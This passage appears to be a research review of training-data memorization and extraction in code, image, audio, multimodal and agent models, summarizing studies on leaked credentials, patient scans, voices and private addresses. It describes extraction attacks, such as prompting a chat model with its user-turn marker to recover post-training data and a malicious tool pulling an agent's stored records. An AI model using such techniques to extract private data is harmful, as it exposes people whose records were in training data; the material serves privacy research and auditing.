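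It's less clear whether guidance has the same effect on copying in images and audio. In theory, stronger guidance pulls an image model's output harder toward a memorized picture. In Stable Audio Open, weakening the guidance left the average similarity unchanged, but that average probably includes many sounds that weren't copies to begin with. A better test would start with audio prompts that reliably produce confirmed copies, then vary the guidance weight and count how many seeds still lead to a copy.

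## Why code differs from prose

Code models learn the same way as text models, so any difference in how much they copy probably comes from the training data or the tests. Some passages of public code have a huge number of copies, because developers paste the same license notice at the top of thousands of files and anyone on GitHub can make a full copy of a project, called a fork. Programming languages also have strict syntax, so a capable model can often finish a line it has never seen. But the same files contain access keys, tables of constants and invented names, which a model can't predict unless it memorized them.

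In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied what a code model copies when it has no prompt. They generated 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, an open Python model with 1.5 billion weights, and searched its training data for identical runs of at least six lines. About 57 percent of the outputs contained one. In a sample of 381 copied snippets, 216 included license or copyright text and 129 included import statements, the lines that load other code. Both usually come at the start of a file, where a model without a prompt tends to begin. When they gave the model the first line of a function instead, the number of snippets with program logic rose from 239 to 304.

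The researchers required identical lines because looser matching, which works for prose, would flag ordinary programming phrases. Some six-line runs may still be conventional enough for a model to produce without having memorized them, and the study did not include unseen code for comparison.

### Code and text in the same test

*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) is the best-known comparison of code with prose. It used 1,000 text passages that occurred at least five times in the Pile, a large public dataset, and 1,000 Python passages from GitHub files with at least five copies. Every passage had already passed an easier test, in which a model saw 100 tokens and correctly produced the next 50. The researchers then gave a range of models only 50 tokens and had them continue by greedy decoding.

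| Model | Main training data | Text completed | Code completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | text | 72.8% | not tested |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | text | 56.3% | 5.8% |
| CodeGen-NL 2B | text | 57.5% | 7.7% |
| CodeGen-Mono 2B | text, then code | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| CodeGen-Mono 16B | text, then code | 22.3% | 47.1% |

The best code model completed 47.1 percent of the code, while Pythia, with less than half as many weights, completed 72.8 percent of the text. The researchers concluded that code models memorize less than text models. These percentages apply only to passages that a model had completed once before, so they don't measure what share of a training set is extractable.

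The researchers also point out a weakness in the comparison. They knew the Pile contained the text passages, but they didn't know exactly what the code models had trained on. If some Python passages were missing from a model's training data, its score would be too low. Some code prefixes may also have had several continuations in the training data, and a model that reproduced the wrong one would have failed the test. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models memorize code less than prose.

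The difference between kinds of code is more convincing because it was measured in the same models with the same test. CodeGen-Mono 16B completed 93 of 135 passages from dictionaries and other data tables (69 percent), compared with 296 of 679 passages of program logic (44 percent). The smallest CodeGen-Mono model completed 38 percent of the data passages and 6 percent of the logic passages. The researchers suggest that models memorize tables because tables contain little to generalize from.

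Al-Kaswan and colleagues also used the text passages to test versions of Pythia trained with and without duplicate files. Removing duplicates barely changed the largest version's completion rate, which fell from 72.8 to 71.8 percent. In the version with one billion weights, the rate rose from 39.6 to 43.7 percent. Pythia's developers had removed only whole files, so a license notice could remain in thousands of otherwise different files. They also trained on the smaller dataset for about one and a half passes, which restored some of the repetition. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing repeated passages.

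*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) later settled the doubt about training data by using StarCoder2, an open code model with a public dataset. The study tested 1,000 Java passages that each had more than three duplicates in that dataset. The largest version of the model, with 15 billion weights, completed 45.5 percent of the passages from a 100-token prefix and 54.9 percent from a 250-token prefix. Widely copied code can clearly be extracted, but the study didn't include prose, so it can't show whether code models or prose models memorize more.

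Recent commercial models also reproduce some public code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) concerns a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the tasks. A model may match a short fix only because the fix is obvious, so comparing the results with those on other code helps to identify memorization. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models reproduced the benchmark's fixes far more often than similar code from outside it. On newer tasks, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that successful solutions were not near-copies of the reference solutions.

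### Extraction before and after fine-tuning

Companies often adapt a code model to their own projects by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2 for three passes on 20,000 Java files with licenses that its developers had excluded from the original training data. Given a 100-token prefix, the 15-billion-weight version completed 45.5 percent of the tested passages from its original training data before fine-tuning and 15.5 percent afterward.

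They also sorted the passages by type. The percentages below follow from their counts for that version.

| Type of passage | Number tested | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data tables | 164 | 81% | 29% |
| License text | 124 | 76% | 12% |
| Program logic | 388 | 35% | 16% |
| Documentation | 173 | 30% | 9% |
| Test code | 50 | 8% | 8% |

Data tables remained the easiest type to extract after fine-tuning, but their extraction rate fell by about two thirds, while the rate for program logic fell by just over half. Salerno and colleagues nevertheless describe tables as the type that fine-tuning affects least.

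Passages may remain in a model's weights even when fine-tuning lowers their extraction rate. In the seven-billion-weight version, the rate fell from 39.5 to 1.5 percent after one pass of fine-tuning and rose to 11.0 percent after the second. The fine-tuning data excluded the test passages, so much of this recovery probably came from information still in the weights. Similar license text in the fine-tuning files may also have helped.

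Fine-tuning also makes the new files extractable. The next table shows how many fine-tuning passages two versions completed from a 100-token prefix. The gain is the percentage-point increase over the same model before fine-tuning.

| Times the passage occurred | 3 billion weights | Gain | 15 billion weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 2.5 | 7.5% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 23.7% | 17.2 | 35.2% | 27.7 |
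| 3 | 45.1% | 32.9 | 54.4% | 41.7 |
| more than 3 | 63.1% | 36.8 | 60.9% | 30.9 |

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more likely to leak fine-tuning data, and they advise companies to prefer larger ones. Only the last row supports this conclusion. For passages that occurred up to three times, the larger model gained more. The first row is most relevant to a company worried about code that exists in only one place, and there the larger model's gain was twice the smaller model's.

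Even before fine-tuning, the models could complete some passages from files that were new to them. In one set of 917 passages, the smallest StarCoder2 completed 120. Of those, 107 were license text, whose wording had already appeared in its training data.

### A license and a configuration file

Suppose a tester gives a code model two 50-token prefixes, and the model correctly continues each one for another 50 tokens. One suffix comes from the MIT License, a standard text that many projects use. The other comes from one small project's configuration file and contains server names, port numbers and an access key. An exact-match test would count both as successes.

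If a model gives each of 50 tokens from the MIT License a probability of 0.999, it has a 95 percent chance of reproducing all of them (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). It would do just as well on the same license in a project published after its training. A match therefore shows that the model memorized the MIT License, but not whether a particular project was in the training data.

In a matched comparison, a license written after the training cutoff would be a better control for the original MIT notice than MIT notices from newer projects. The newer notices would score as high as the original, so the tester would find no memorization. Cooper and colleagues wouldn't accept them as controls, because the training data contains near-duplicates of them.

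For the configuration file, suppose that 30 of the 50 tokens are punctuation and common setting names, and the other 20 encode arbitrary values. A model that had never seen the file might give the first group a probability of 0.9 each and the second group 0.01 each. Its chance of producing the whole suffix would be

0.9³⁰ × 0.01²⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴²

Prediction can't plausibly explain a match this unlikely, so the model must have trained on the file or a copy of it. The tester still couldn't tell whether the source was the original project, a fork or a tutorial that quotes the file. If the file were a default template that thousands of projects include, the match would be no stronger evidence than the license match.

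### Credentials and keys

A short match may be a coincidence, as *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out. Access keys, which programs send to prove that they may use a service, are an exception because they are short but random. A Google key has 35 characters after a fixed opening, and each can be any of 64 symbols, so there are 64³⁵, or about 10⁶³, possible keys. If a model's guesses are random, the number of accidental matches to expect is

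attempts × real keys / possible keys

A trillion random guesses checked against a billion real keys would give about 10⁻⁴² matches on average. But there are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a million random guesses checked against a billion real numbers would give about 100,000 matches. Reproducing a short string is therefore strong evidence of memorization only if the string is one of a vast number of possibilities and the prompt doesn't reveal it. Sample keys from tutorials, such as "12345", are too easy to guess to count as strong evidence.

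A model generally has to memorize a random key to predict it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes experiments with invented codes in fine-tuning data. The risk of memorization was greatest when the model couldn't work out the code from its input, and lowest when the input directly showed the code. The experiments compare risk between situations, and the paper warns against using them to estimate the risk for real private records.

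*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu et al., 2024) tested five open models on 1,200 public code files that had contained credentials. Of the 6,000 strings the models produced, 2,684 looked like valid credentials and 1,076 were real, meaning a service accepted them or they appeared in public code. Most of the valid-looking strings were therefore invented, so a correct format alone is poor evidence of memorization. The largest group of real credentials was test keys for the payment company Stripe, so the total overstates the potential harm.

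Real and invented keys also had different token probabilities. With real Google keys, the model's probabilities were lower for the first few tokens but above 0.9 by the tenth. With invented keys, they stayed scattered. Memorization should produce the rise seen with real keys, because many keys share an opening but a few more characters are enough to identify one.

Context probably makes keys much easier to extract. Yang and colleagues generated 20,000 outputs without a prompt, and these contained only 25 keys from the training data, along with 914 email addresses. They used a different, older model, so the comparison with Nie and colleagues' results is only rough.

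In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on code in which they had planted 100 keys from each of five services. With ordinary greedy decoding, the models returned an average of 28, 30 and 44 of the 100 keys per service. Recovery varied widely by key type, with Llama 3 8B returning 59 of the Google keys but only 14 of the OpenAI keys.

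The same researchers also obtained keys from three existing models, Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They published six examples with the middle of each key hidden, and reported that every full key had a match on GitHub. They didn't check whether the keys still worked. The matches suggest that the models retained credentials already leaked in public, but they don't show that any model revealed a key from private code. Six selected examples can't show how often this happens.

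### Functional memorization

A model can copy what a program does without copying its text. It might rename the variables, reorder the steps or use a different kind of loop. A model can paraphrase prose too, but with code, researchers can run two programs and check whether they behave the same way. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* to look for copies that text comparisons miss.

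They compared a target model, which had trained on a given function, with a reference model that was as similar as possible but hadn't trained on that data. Both received the function's first line and the code before it. If x is the original function and y is a model's version, then

functional similarity(x, y) = inputs on which x and y behave identically / inputs tested

Meeus and colleagues call a function functionally memorized if it meets three conditions:

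- The target model's version has a functional similarity of at least 0.8.
- Its text similarity to the original is below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared short runs of tokens.
- The reference model's version has a functional similarity below 0.8.

With ten inputs, the target model's version must match the original's behavior on at least eight, and the reference model's version may match it on no more than seven. Behavior includes the function's return value, error messages, changes to stored data and files written.

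Most functions from real projects can't run by themselves, because they depend on other code or outside services. The researchers had AI coding agents build a working environment for each function and choose about ten varied inputs. They required at least eight valid inputs that together ran 80 percent of the function's lines. This gave a usable result for about 90 percent of the functions.

The experiment covered four open models and five programming languages, with up to 5,000 functions per dataset. The researchers had a language model select functions with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as business rules. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a completely restructured version with a BLEU score of only 0.26, but it behaved the same way as the original on 80 percent of the inputs. The reference model's version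 did not match the original's behavior on any of the inputs.

| Target model | Functionally memorized |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 1.0–3.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder 15B and CrystalCoder 7B | 0.3–0.5% |

By comparison, 0.3 to 1.0 percent of functions across all the models were memorized nearly word for word. The text test missed 92.2 percent of the functions that the behavior test flagged, and 66.9 percent of the functions that the text test flagged didn't behave like the original. Many of these shared only boilerplate or part of the code. An audit that relies on either test alone would miss many functions that the other flags.

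Some of these cases may reflect better programming ability rather than memorization. The reference models were earlier versions of the targets, or a version without the extra Python training, so the targets had trained on much more than the tested functions. Greater skill can't explain how a model knows one company's fixed values for a list of cities, but it could explain a correct version of a more routine function. Testing the target and reference models on functions that neither had seen would show how much of the difference comes from skill.

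Python functions that OLMo 3 32B reproduced only in behavior had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data with similar logic but different text, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. Functions that it copied nearly word for word had more textual near-duplicates, 4.8 on average compared with 0.2. Developers who remove only textual duplicates would therefore leave in most of the near-duplicates associated with functional copies. But if dozens of other functions contain similar logic, the model may have learned it from them, so a functional match is weaker evidence that it memorized one owner's code.

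Running each function takes two to five minutes, so Meeus and colleagues also tried having a language model judge whether two functions do the same thing. The best judge found 68 percent of the true matches while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. Text measures found 26 to 29 percent with the same rate of wrong flags. About 2 percent of the functions in the test dataset were true matches, so among 10,000 functions the judge would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98. Auditors would still need to run the flagged functions.

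## Private data in multimodal and agentic systems

An access key, email address or phone number is useless if one character is wrong, but a blurred, cropped or noisy copy of a face, voice or medical scan can still identify someone. A low rate of exact copying therefore protects people better in text than in images or sound. Even in text, the protection is incomplete because a paraphrased medical note still reveals the diagnosis.

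### Scans and faces

Brain folds differ from person to person, and earlier work cited by Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* matched brain scans to patients with 100 percent accuracy. The researchers count a generated scan as a copy even if its position, angle, brightness or noise differs slightly from the original's. Pixel comparisons fail on such copies, and general image embeddings often miss anatomical detail, so they trained a network to detect them. On scans with realistic distortions, it scored an average of 46 points higher than existing measures on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed copies and false alarms.

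Published copying rates for medical images are far higher than Stable Diffusion's. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites a study in which diffusion models leaked 59 percent of a small set of angiography images and 33 percent of a larger set of knee scans. According to Scardace and colleagues, a 2026 study of several kinds of scan by Dar and colleagues found that models had memorized more than 37 percent of patient records, and that nearly 70 percent of the generated images were copies of a patient's scan. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024) shows that models can copy three-dimensional scans without any prompt. These rates don't show that scans are easier to memorize than photographs, because medical datasets are usually small, which favors memorization, and the tests accept looser matches than the Stable Diffusion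 search did.

To identify the patient in a generated scan, someone would also need a named scan of the same patient, which few outsiders have. *CheXGenBench* (2025) estimates part of this risk with a network that predicts whether two chest X-rays come from the same person. Removing names from the training data may not help much. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) reports that the tokens in chest X-ray captions that contribute most to memorization are those that standard de-identification inserts.

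A common test for whether an artificial face exposes someone in the generator's training data can be badly wrong. Developers generate artificial faces to train face recognition systems without using real people's photographs. To test one for leaks, researchers find the most similar real face and check whether a recognition system accepts the two as the same person. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) used this kind of search and reported leaks in six collections of artificial faces.

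In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on photographs that the generators had never used. Every face in one artificial collection, SynFace, matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, which has 494,000 photographs. The researchers had set the recognizer to confuse different people in 0.1 percent of comparisons, so a face would match about 494 of those photographs by chance. The results also depended on the recognizer. When the researchers compared another artificial collection with a single set of photographs, one recognizer matched 0.3 percent of the faces and another matched 97.4 percent.

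Their alternative resembles the matched comparison for text. Let s be the similarity between a random artificial face and the nearest real one, and let r be the similarity between a random real face and the nearest photograph of somebody else. Then

Scaled Overlap = 100 × Pr(r < s)

A score of 50 means that artificial faces are no closer to real people than real people are to one another, and higher scores suggest a leak. The researchers found leaks in three of nine collections. The worst was in CemiFace, and it came mainly from identity information given to the generator as input rather than from memorized training images.

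### Voices and video

A memorized voice can do harm even if the model never repeats a sentence from the training recordings. *Multi-speaker Text-to-speech Training with Speaker Anonymized Data* (2024) points out that someone could use the voice to fool a system that identifies people by how they sound. Many current speech generators can imitate anyone from a short sample, so memorization adds most to the risk for people whose recordings an attacker doesn't already have.

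Experiments on speech generators have mostly tested membership, or whether particular data was used in training. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three generators on public collections of speech, then gave each model a recording and its transcript and had it read the transcript in the same voice. A trained scorer used the output's similarity to the original to predict whether the recording had been in the fine-tuning data. The AUC, the chance that a random training item scores higher than a random outside item, was 0.80 to 0.90 for individual recordings (0.5 is guessing). For the easier question of whether the data included a given speaker, it ranged from just above 0.80 to nearly 1. In both tests the tester already had recordings of the speaker, so the models didn't reveal an unknown voice.

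Membership tests on audio are easy to get wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) examined models that take sound as input and answer in text. Tests appeared to succeed largely because the training clips differed acoustically from clips outside the training data, and results fell close to chance once the researchers controlled for these differences. Cai and colleagues reduced this problem by also comparing recordings of the same speakers, and their test still worked.

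Speech recognizers can leak private details as text. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) describes an attack that replaces a name with silence in a spoken sentence about where someone lives. A recognizer that has memorized the sentence may fill in the name. *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* (2024) found that sensitive data can leak even if developers used it only in pretraining, before adapting the model to its task. Neither study recovered a private recording from a speech generator's weights.

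*Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024) shows that video diffusion models can also replicate their training videos, by combining memorized foregrounds and backgrounds. A test that compares whole clips could miss such a copy, even if a person in it were recognizable. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a model given no prompt reproduced clips from UCF-101, a public collection of short action videos, and that video models can reproduce still images from their training data. These results show that copying happens, but they don't measure how often a model would expose private footage.

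### Documents with the answer removed

Models that read documents take an image as input but answer in text, so they can leak exact details. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three such models on roughly 40,000 questions about scanned business documents. They then covered the answer on the page with a white box and asked the training question again. Because a good model can sometimes work out a missing answer from the rest of the page, they trained a second model without the test documents and discarded every answer that it also got right.

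Even when trained on sharp images, a model called Donut produced 63 of 4,654 hidden answers (1.4 percent). When trained on the blurriest images, it produced 756 (16 percent). Pinto and colleagues think this happens because a model that can't read an answer has to memorize it to reduce its training error. The recovered answers included personal details, such as names and ticket numbers, that occurred only once in the training data. PaLI-3, the largest of the three models, produced no such details when trained at its highest resolution.

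The exact training question helped extraction more than the rest of the page did. In this respect, the question works like a specific caption. Training the models to decline when the answer wasn't visible reduced the extraction of personal details to zero, although a model that declines may still store them in its weights. *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* (2023) also found that a model gave sensitive answers that were missing from the document it was shown.

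### Learning in one medium and answering in another

A person may ask a developer to delete a photograph without knowing that the model can also identify them from text. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this link between images and text using 100 invented people. Each person had a name, 100 generated photographs and 100 written descriptions for training, and one more photograph and description for testing. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, an open model that accepts text and images, to name the person from either photographs or descriptions, then tested it on both.

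| Trained on | Correct name from a new description | Correct name from a new photograph |
|---|---|---|
| descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| photographs | 62–68% | 100% |

These figures come from runs in which the model also learned each person's favorite number, a stand-in for private data. Knowledge transferred more easily from photographs to text than from text to photographs. Larger models did better in both media, but the gap remained. Adding matched pictures and captions of similar people narrowed the gap, but adding ordinary captioned photographs did not.

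Some of the transfer may be guesswork. The researchers chose names to suit each person's gender and one of eight demographic backgrounds, so each of the 16 combinations has about six people. A model that recognized the combination and had learned the list of names would be right about one time in six, or 17 percent, without recognizing anyone. That is well below 35 percent, but well above the 1 percent expected from a random choice among 100 names.

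In the experiment most relevant to privacy, the model learned to name people in photographs and, separately, to give each name's number. Given a new photograph, it produced the correct number 65 percent of the time, although training had never paired photographs with numbers. When the researchers used descriptions instead of photographs throughout, it was correct only 11 percent of the time. A model can therefore reveal a private fact in response to a photograph even if it learned that fact only from text.

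To imitate deletion, Wen and colleagues trained the models further with the wrong names. When they did this in the medium from which a model had learned the names, accuracy fell about equally in both media. When a model had learned names from photographs and they retrained it on descriptions, it lost the link from descriptions to names but could still name most people from photographs. A developer who tries to delete a person's data through text and tests only with text could wrongly conclude that the deletion worked. Real deletion methods may behave differently from this simple substitute.

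The researchers also printed each person's number on the training photographs while teaching the model only the names. They could not extract the numbers directly, but after 100 passes a membership test distinguished the right number from a wrong one with an AUC of about 0.70. The model had therefore retained some information about the numbers, even though it did not need them for its task.

### Contrastive models

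CLIP and similar models are contrastive, which means that they learn to give matching items, such as a photograph and its caption, similar vectors and unrelated items different ones. They don't generate pictures or sound, so extraction tests don't apply to them. Researchers instead train two models, one with a given pair and one without it, and compare how well each aligns the pair:

memorization = alignment in the model trained with the pair − alignment in the model trained without it

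*Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP memorizes wrongly captioned pictures the most. Its measure uses alignment, which is the similarity between the picture's vector and the caption's, minus their similarity to unrelated captions and pictures. When 500 of 5,000 test pictures were given a wrong caption, those pictures scored 0.586 on average and the rest 0.440. This is probably because no general pattern links a picture to the wrong caption, so the model can match the two only by memorizing the pair. If the same holds for names, a photograph labeled with the wrong person's name would be more likely to be memorized than a correctly labeled one.

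The study also found that CLIP's text encoder contributes more to memorization than its image encoder. In *MultiMem*, Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026) extended the measure to models that also handle audio and video. Text contributed most, followed by video, images and audio. These scores aren't evidence of how much generators copy, although the order resembles their published copying rates. The scores measure how much training on an item changed its vectors, which can change a great deal without any generator being able to reproduce the item. The small datasets and the use of a different encoder for each medium also limit the comparison. Speech encoders retain similar traces of their training recordings, according to *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026).

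### Later training can expose earlier data

Private text can become extractable long after a model trained on it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* calls this assisted memorization. The researchers inserted addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia text, each one once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. After every tenth of the training run, they saved the model, prompted it with 25,000 unrelated ten-token openings, and searched the outputs for the addresses.

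Some addresses appeared as soon as the model had trained on them, and some of those later disappeared. Up to a third of the memorization was assisted, meaning that the address emerged only during later training. To test whether these addresses would have emerged anyway, the researchers repeated the later training seven times for each of four addresses, using fresh text. The address emerged in 36 percent of the runs on average, so the choice of later text matters, although four addresses is a small sample. The researchers also found that removing later text with overlapping names eliminated nearly all of the effect, which fits this result.

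One person's data can therefore affect another's privacy. Adding more people's addresses to the training data increased the extraction of other addresses by as much as 7.5 times. Removing some people's addresses and retraining led the model to reproduce addresses it hadn't reproduced before, so honoring one person's deletion request could expose someone else.

Later training can make a model leak more memorized private data even when the training contains no personal data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three existing models on about 1,000 factual questions, none of which involved an email address. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct answers. Before and after training, they asked each model for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, with ten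 attempts per question.

| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals barely changed, so its increase can't come from a greater willingness to answer. The researchers left out addresses in six common formats, such as first name, dot, last name, because a model could guess those. They also asked for 100 invented addresses, and the models never produced one. This control is weaker than it looks, because the invented addresses ended in arbitrary digits that a model couldn't guess, but it might guess a real address in a less common format. Zhang and Mireshghallah also reported each model at the point in training where it revealed the most, which inflates the gains a little. Neither problem is likely to explain 43 additional addresses from DeepSeek-V3.1.

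Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leaks of this kind are guesses. They measured how much of an address or phone number the prompt already gave away:

cue = longest run of characters shared by prompt and target / length of target

Tests covered models with up to 13 billion weights in 32 languages. Given the text that preceded each item, the largest model recovered 1.08 percent of email addresses and 0.23 percent of phone numbers. On average, the prompt already contained 90 percent of an address the model recovered, compared with 50 percent of one it missed. Many recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the prompt overlapped little with the target, recovery was close to zero in every language.

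These results show that recovering an address from a person's name is poor evidence of memorization, but the models may still have memorized some of the addresses, because a model can memorize an address that it could also have guessed. Zhang and Mireshghallah's results suggest that much larger models do memorize some addresses that are hard to guess. But the Enron emails have been public for two decades, and an ordinary person's address probably appears in far fewer places.

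### Extracting post-training data

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations and tasks, which may include material from users. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to extract this post-training data. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's, and these markers appear only in post-training. If a tester enters just the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user's question itself, often one that closely resembles a training question.

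The researchers generated a million outputs this way from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with its post-training data. String comparison found almost no copies. Comparing text embeddings, which are similar for passages with similar meanings, found at least ten times as many. One generated arithmetic problem differed from the training version mainly in its wrong answer options. It scored 0.986 by embedding but 0.699 by string comparison, below that method's usual cutoff of 0.9.

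The lower count may matter more for privacy. A model that learned the style of arithmetic problems could write many close matches without having memorized any of them, and the researchers didn't compare its outputs with similar problems from outside the training data. A match in meaning also doesn't show that the model would reproduce a name or an address exactly. The extracted data were still useful for training, since a smaller OLMo 2 model trained on them did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data.

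Models can reproduce their reinforcement learning data word for word. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, reproduced some of its training questions exactly. This surprised Barbero and colleagues because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to repeat the question. The training raised the model's probability of generating some questions from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

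Their method requires control over the markers, which is possible with open models but not with most commercial services. A user's question can also leak in other ways. For example, Wang and Asokan used diffusion language models to reconstruct the question from the answer.

Developers also train models on agent traces, which record an agent's steps, including the files it opened and the results its tools returned. These traces could contain a lot of private data. Barbero and colleagues tested only question-and-answer data, but their results make it plausible that some of the private data in traces could be extracted too. No comparable result for agent traces seems to be public.

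### Three sources of an agent's leak

Suppose an AI agent that handles someone's email includes a stranger's phone number in a reply. The number could have come from three places:

- the model's weights, if the number was in the training data
- the current context or the agent's stored memory, if the user or an earlier conversation supplied it
- a tool, if the agent found the number in a file, a database or a web search

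Only the first is training-data memorization, although all three can harm the stranger. A company can restrict what a tool returns or delete a record from memory, but removing something from the weights requires further training or a new model.

Deleting a stored record may not be enough either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, treat stored memory as a separate kind of memorization. They measure how well an agent recalls what its user needs, how much an attacker can extract, and how much of a deleted item survives elsewhere, such as in a summary the agent wrote earlier. Memory can also leak through tools. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a malicious tool obtained up to 80 percent of an agent's stored records, though this figure does not measure how much the model's weights had memorized.

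A tester could often identify where a number in an agent's reply came from by replacing it with an invented one throughout the agent's memory, files and search results, then repeating the task. If the new reply contains the invented number, the agent took it from one of those places. If it contains the original, the number probably came from the model's weights. Removing the original text altogether would be a worse test, because that text might have prompted the model to produce a memorized number.

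### What agents change

Agents give a model long inputs, which may include web pages or emails that were in its training data. Such text can act as a prefix for whatever followed it in the training data, though it is unknown how often agents encounter such text. The effect may be weaker than in a prefix test, because an agent usually answers a request about the text instead of continuing it, and other instructions and tool results surround the text.

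Agents also call the model many times per task, which gives a memorized item more chances to appear. But the extra calls increase the risk only if some of the prompts have a realistic chance of producing the item, and ten thousand calls about unrelated spreadsheets may include no such prompt.

Outputs from multimodal and agentic systems are harder to check for personal data. A safeguard that searches only an agent's messages will miss a name drawn into a chart, spoken in an audio file or assembled by a program when it runs. *Voice Agents* (2026) notes that speech tokens can reveal who is speaking even when the transcript looks harmless. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) points out that recordings can also expose bystanders.

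| Measured | Inferred for agents |
|---|---|
| Longer prefixes usually bring back more memorized text. | Files and web pages in an agent's context often serve as such prefixes. |
| Reinforcement learning on factual questions made memorized addresses easier to extract. | Reinforcement learning on agent tasks has the same effect. |
| Exact-match tests miss copied pictures, copied music and rewritten code. | Agents put memorized private data into files that safeguards don't read. |

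Tools could also weaken the protection that text gets from having to be exact to be useful. A model might retain a person's name and employer but get one character of the email address wrong, so the address it produces on its own wouldn't work. An agent with a search tool could use the name and employer to find the correct one. This, too, is an inference. Such a leak would be hard to classify because the tool would find the address using details stored in the model's weights.

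## Hazardous training content and exact recall

Training data can contain explanations of harmful methods, long technical sequences, malicious code and images of child sexual abuse. A low rate of exact copying reduces the danger from some of this material but makes almost no difference to the rest.

### What has to be exact

An explanation of a harmful method works in almost any wording, just as a bread recipe does. After training on thousands of recipes, a model can give the right quantities and oven temperature without repeating a long run of words from any of them.

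A long DNA sequence or table of constants can't be paraphrased, because its content is the exact order of the characters. Malicious code depends only partly on exact recall. One wrong token can stop a program from running, but a programmer or coding agent can use the error message to fix it. A model can also write different code that does the same thing.

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries. A generated copy harms the child in it if someone can recognize the picture, even when every pixel has changed.

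The table applies the factors from earlier sections to each kind of content.

| Content | Likely repetition | Length | Cue | Does a nearly correct copy work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a method explained in prose | often high, in many wordings | sentences to pages | an ordinary question | yes |
| a long technical sequence | varies, with many near-duplicates among related sequences | often thousands of tokens | the opening of the sequence or of a close relative | sometimes |
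| malicious code | high for widely shared programs, low for others | up to thousands of tokens | the first lines or a description | often, after repairs |
| an illegal image | higher for images that keep circulating | a whole picture | a caption | yes |

These entries are inferences from harmless data, such as novels, open-source code, ordinary photographs and licensed music. No published study seems to have measured verbatim extraction of hazardous content from an image, audio or multimodal model. The effects of repetition and cues probably carry over to hazardous content, because they follow from how models learn. The extraction rates may not, because some developers filter hazardous material out of their data and train their models to refuse requests for it.

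The low rates of exact copying in image and audio models offer no protection against hazardous methods, because a labeled diagram or spoken explanation can convey a method as well as a page of text. They offer more protection against the reproduction of a long sequence, since a single blurred or misheard character could make it unusable.

### Knowledge without copying

A failed extraction test shows only that the model didn't reproduce a particular passage from a particular prompt. The model may still be able to answer questions about the subject. For example, a model that doesn't reproduce any of the bread recipes in its training data when tested could still explain how to bake a loaf.

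Removing verbatim copies from the training data also doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge, since the same facts usually appear reworded in other documents. The model may even still recite the text, because near-duplicates can remain, as they did in the deletion experiments. Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens in training, prevents long exact copies much more reliably, but a model can still learn what a text means from the other tokens. A developer could therefore bring the extraction rate close to zero without making the model any less dangerous.

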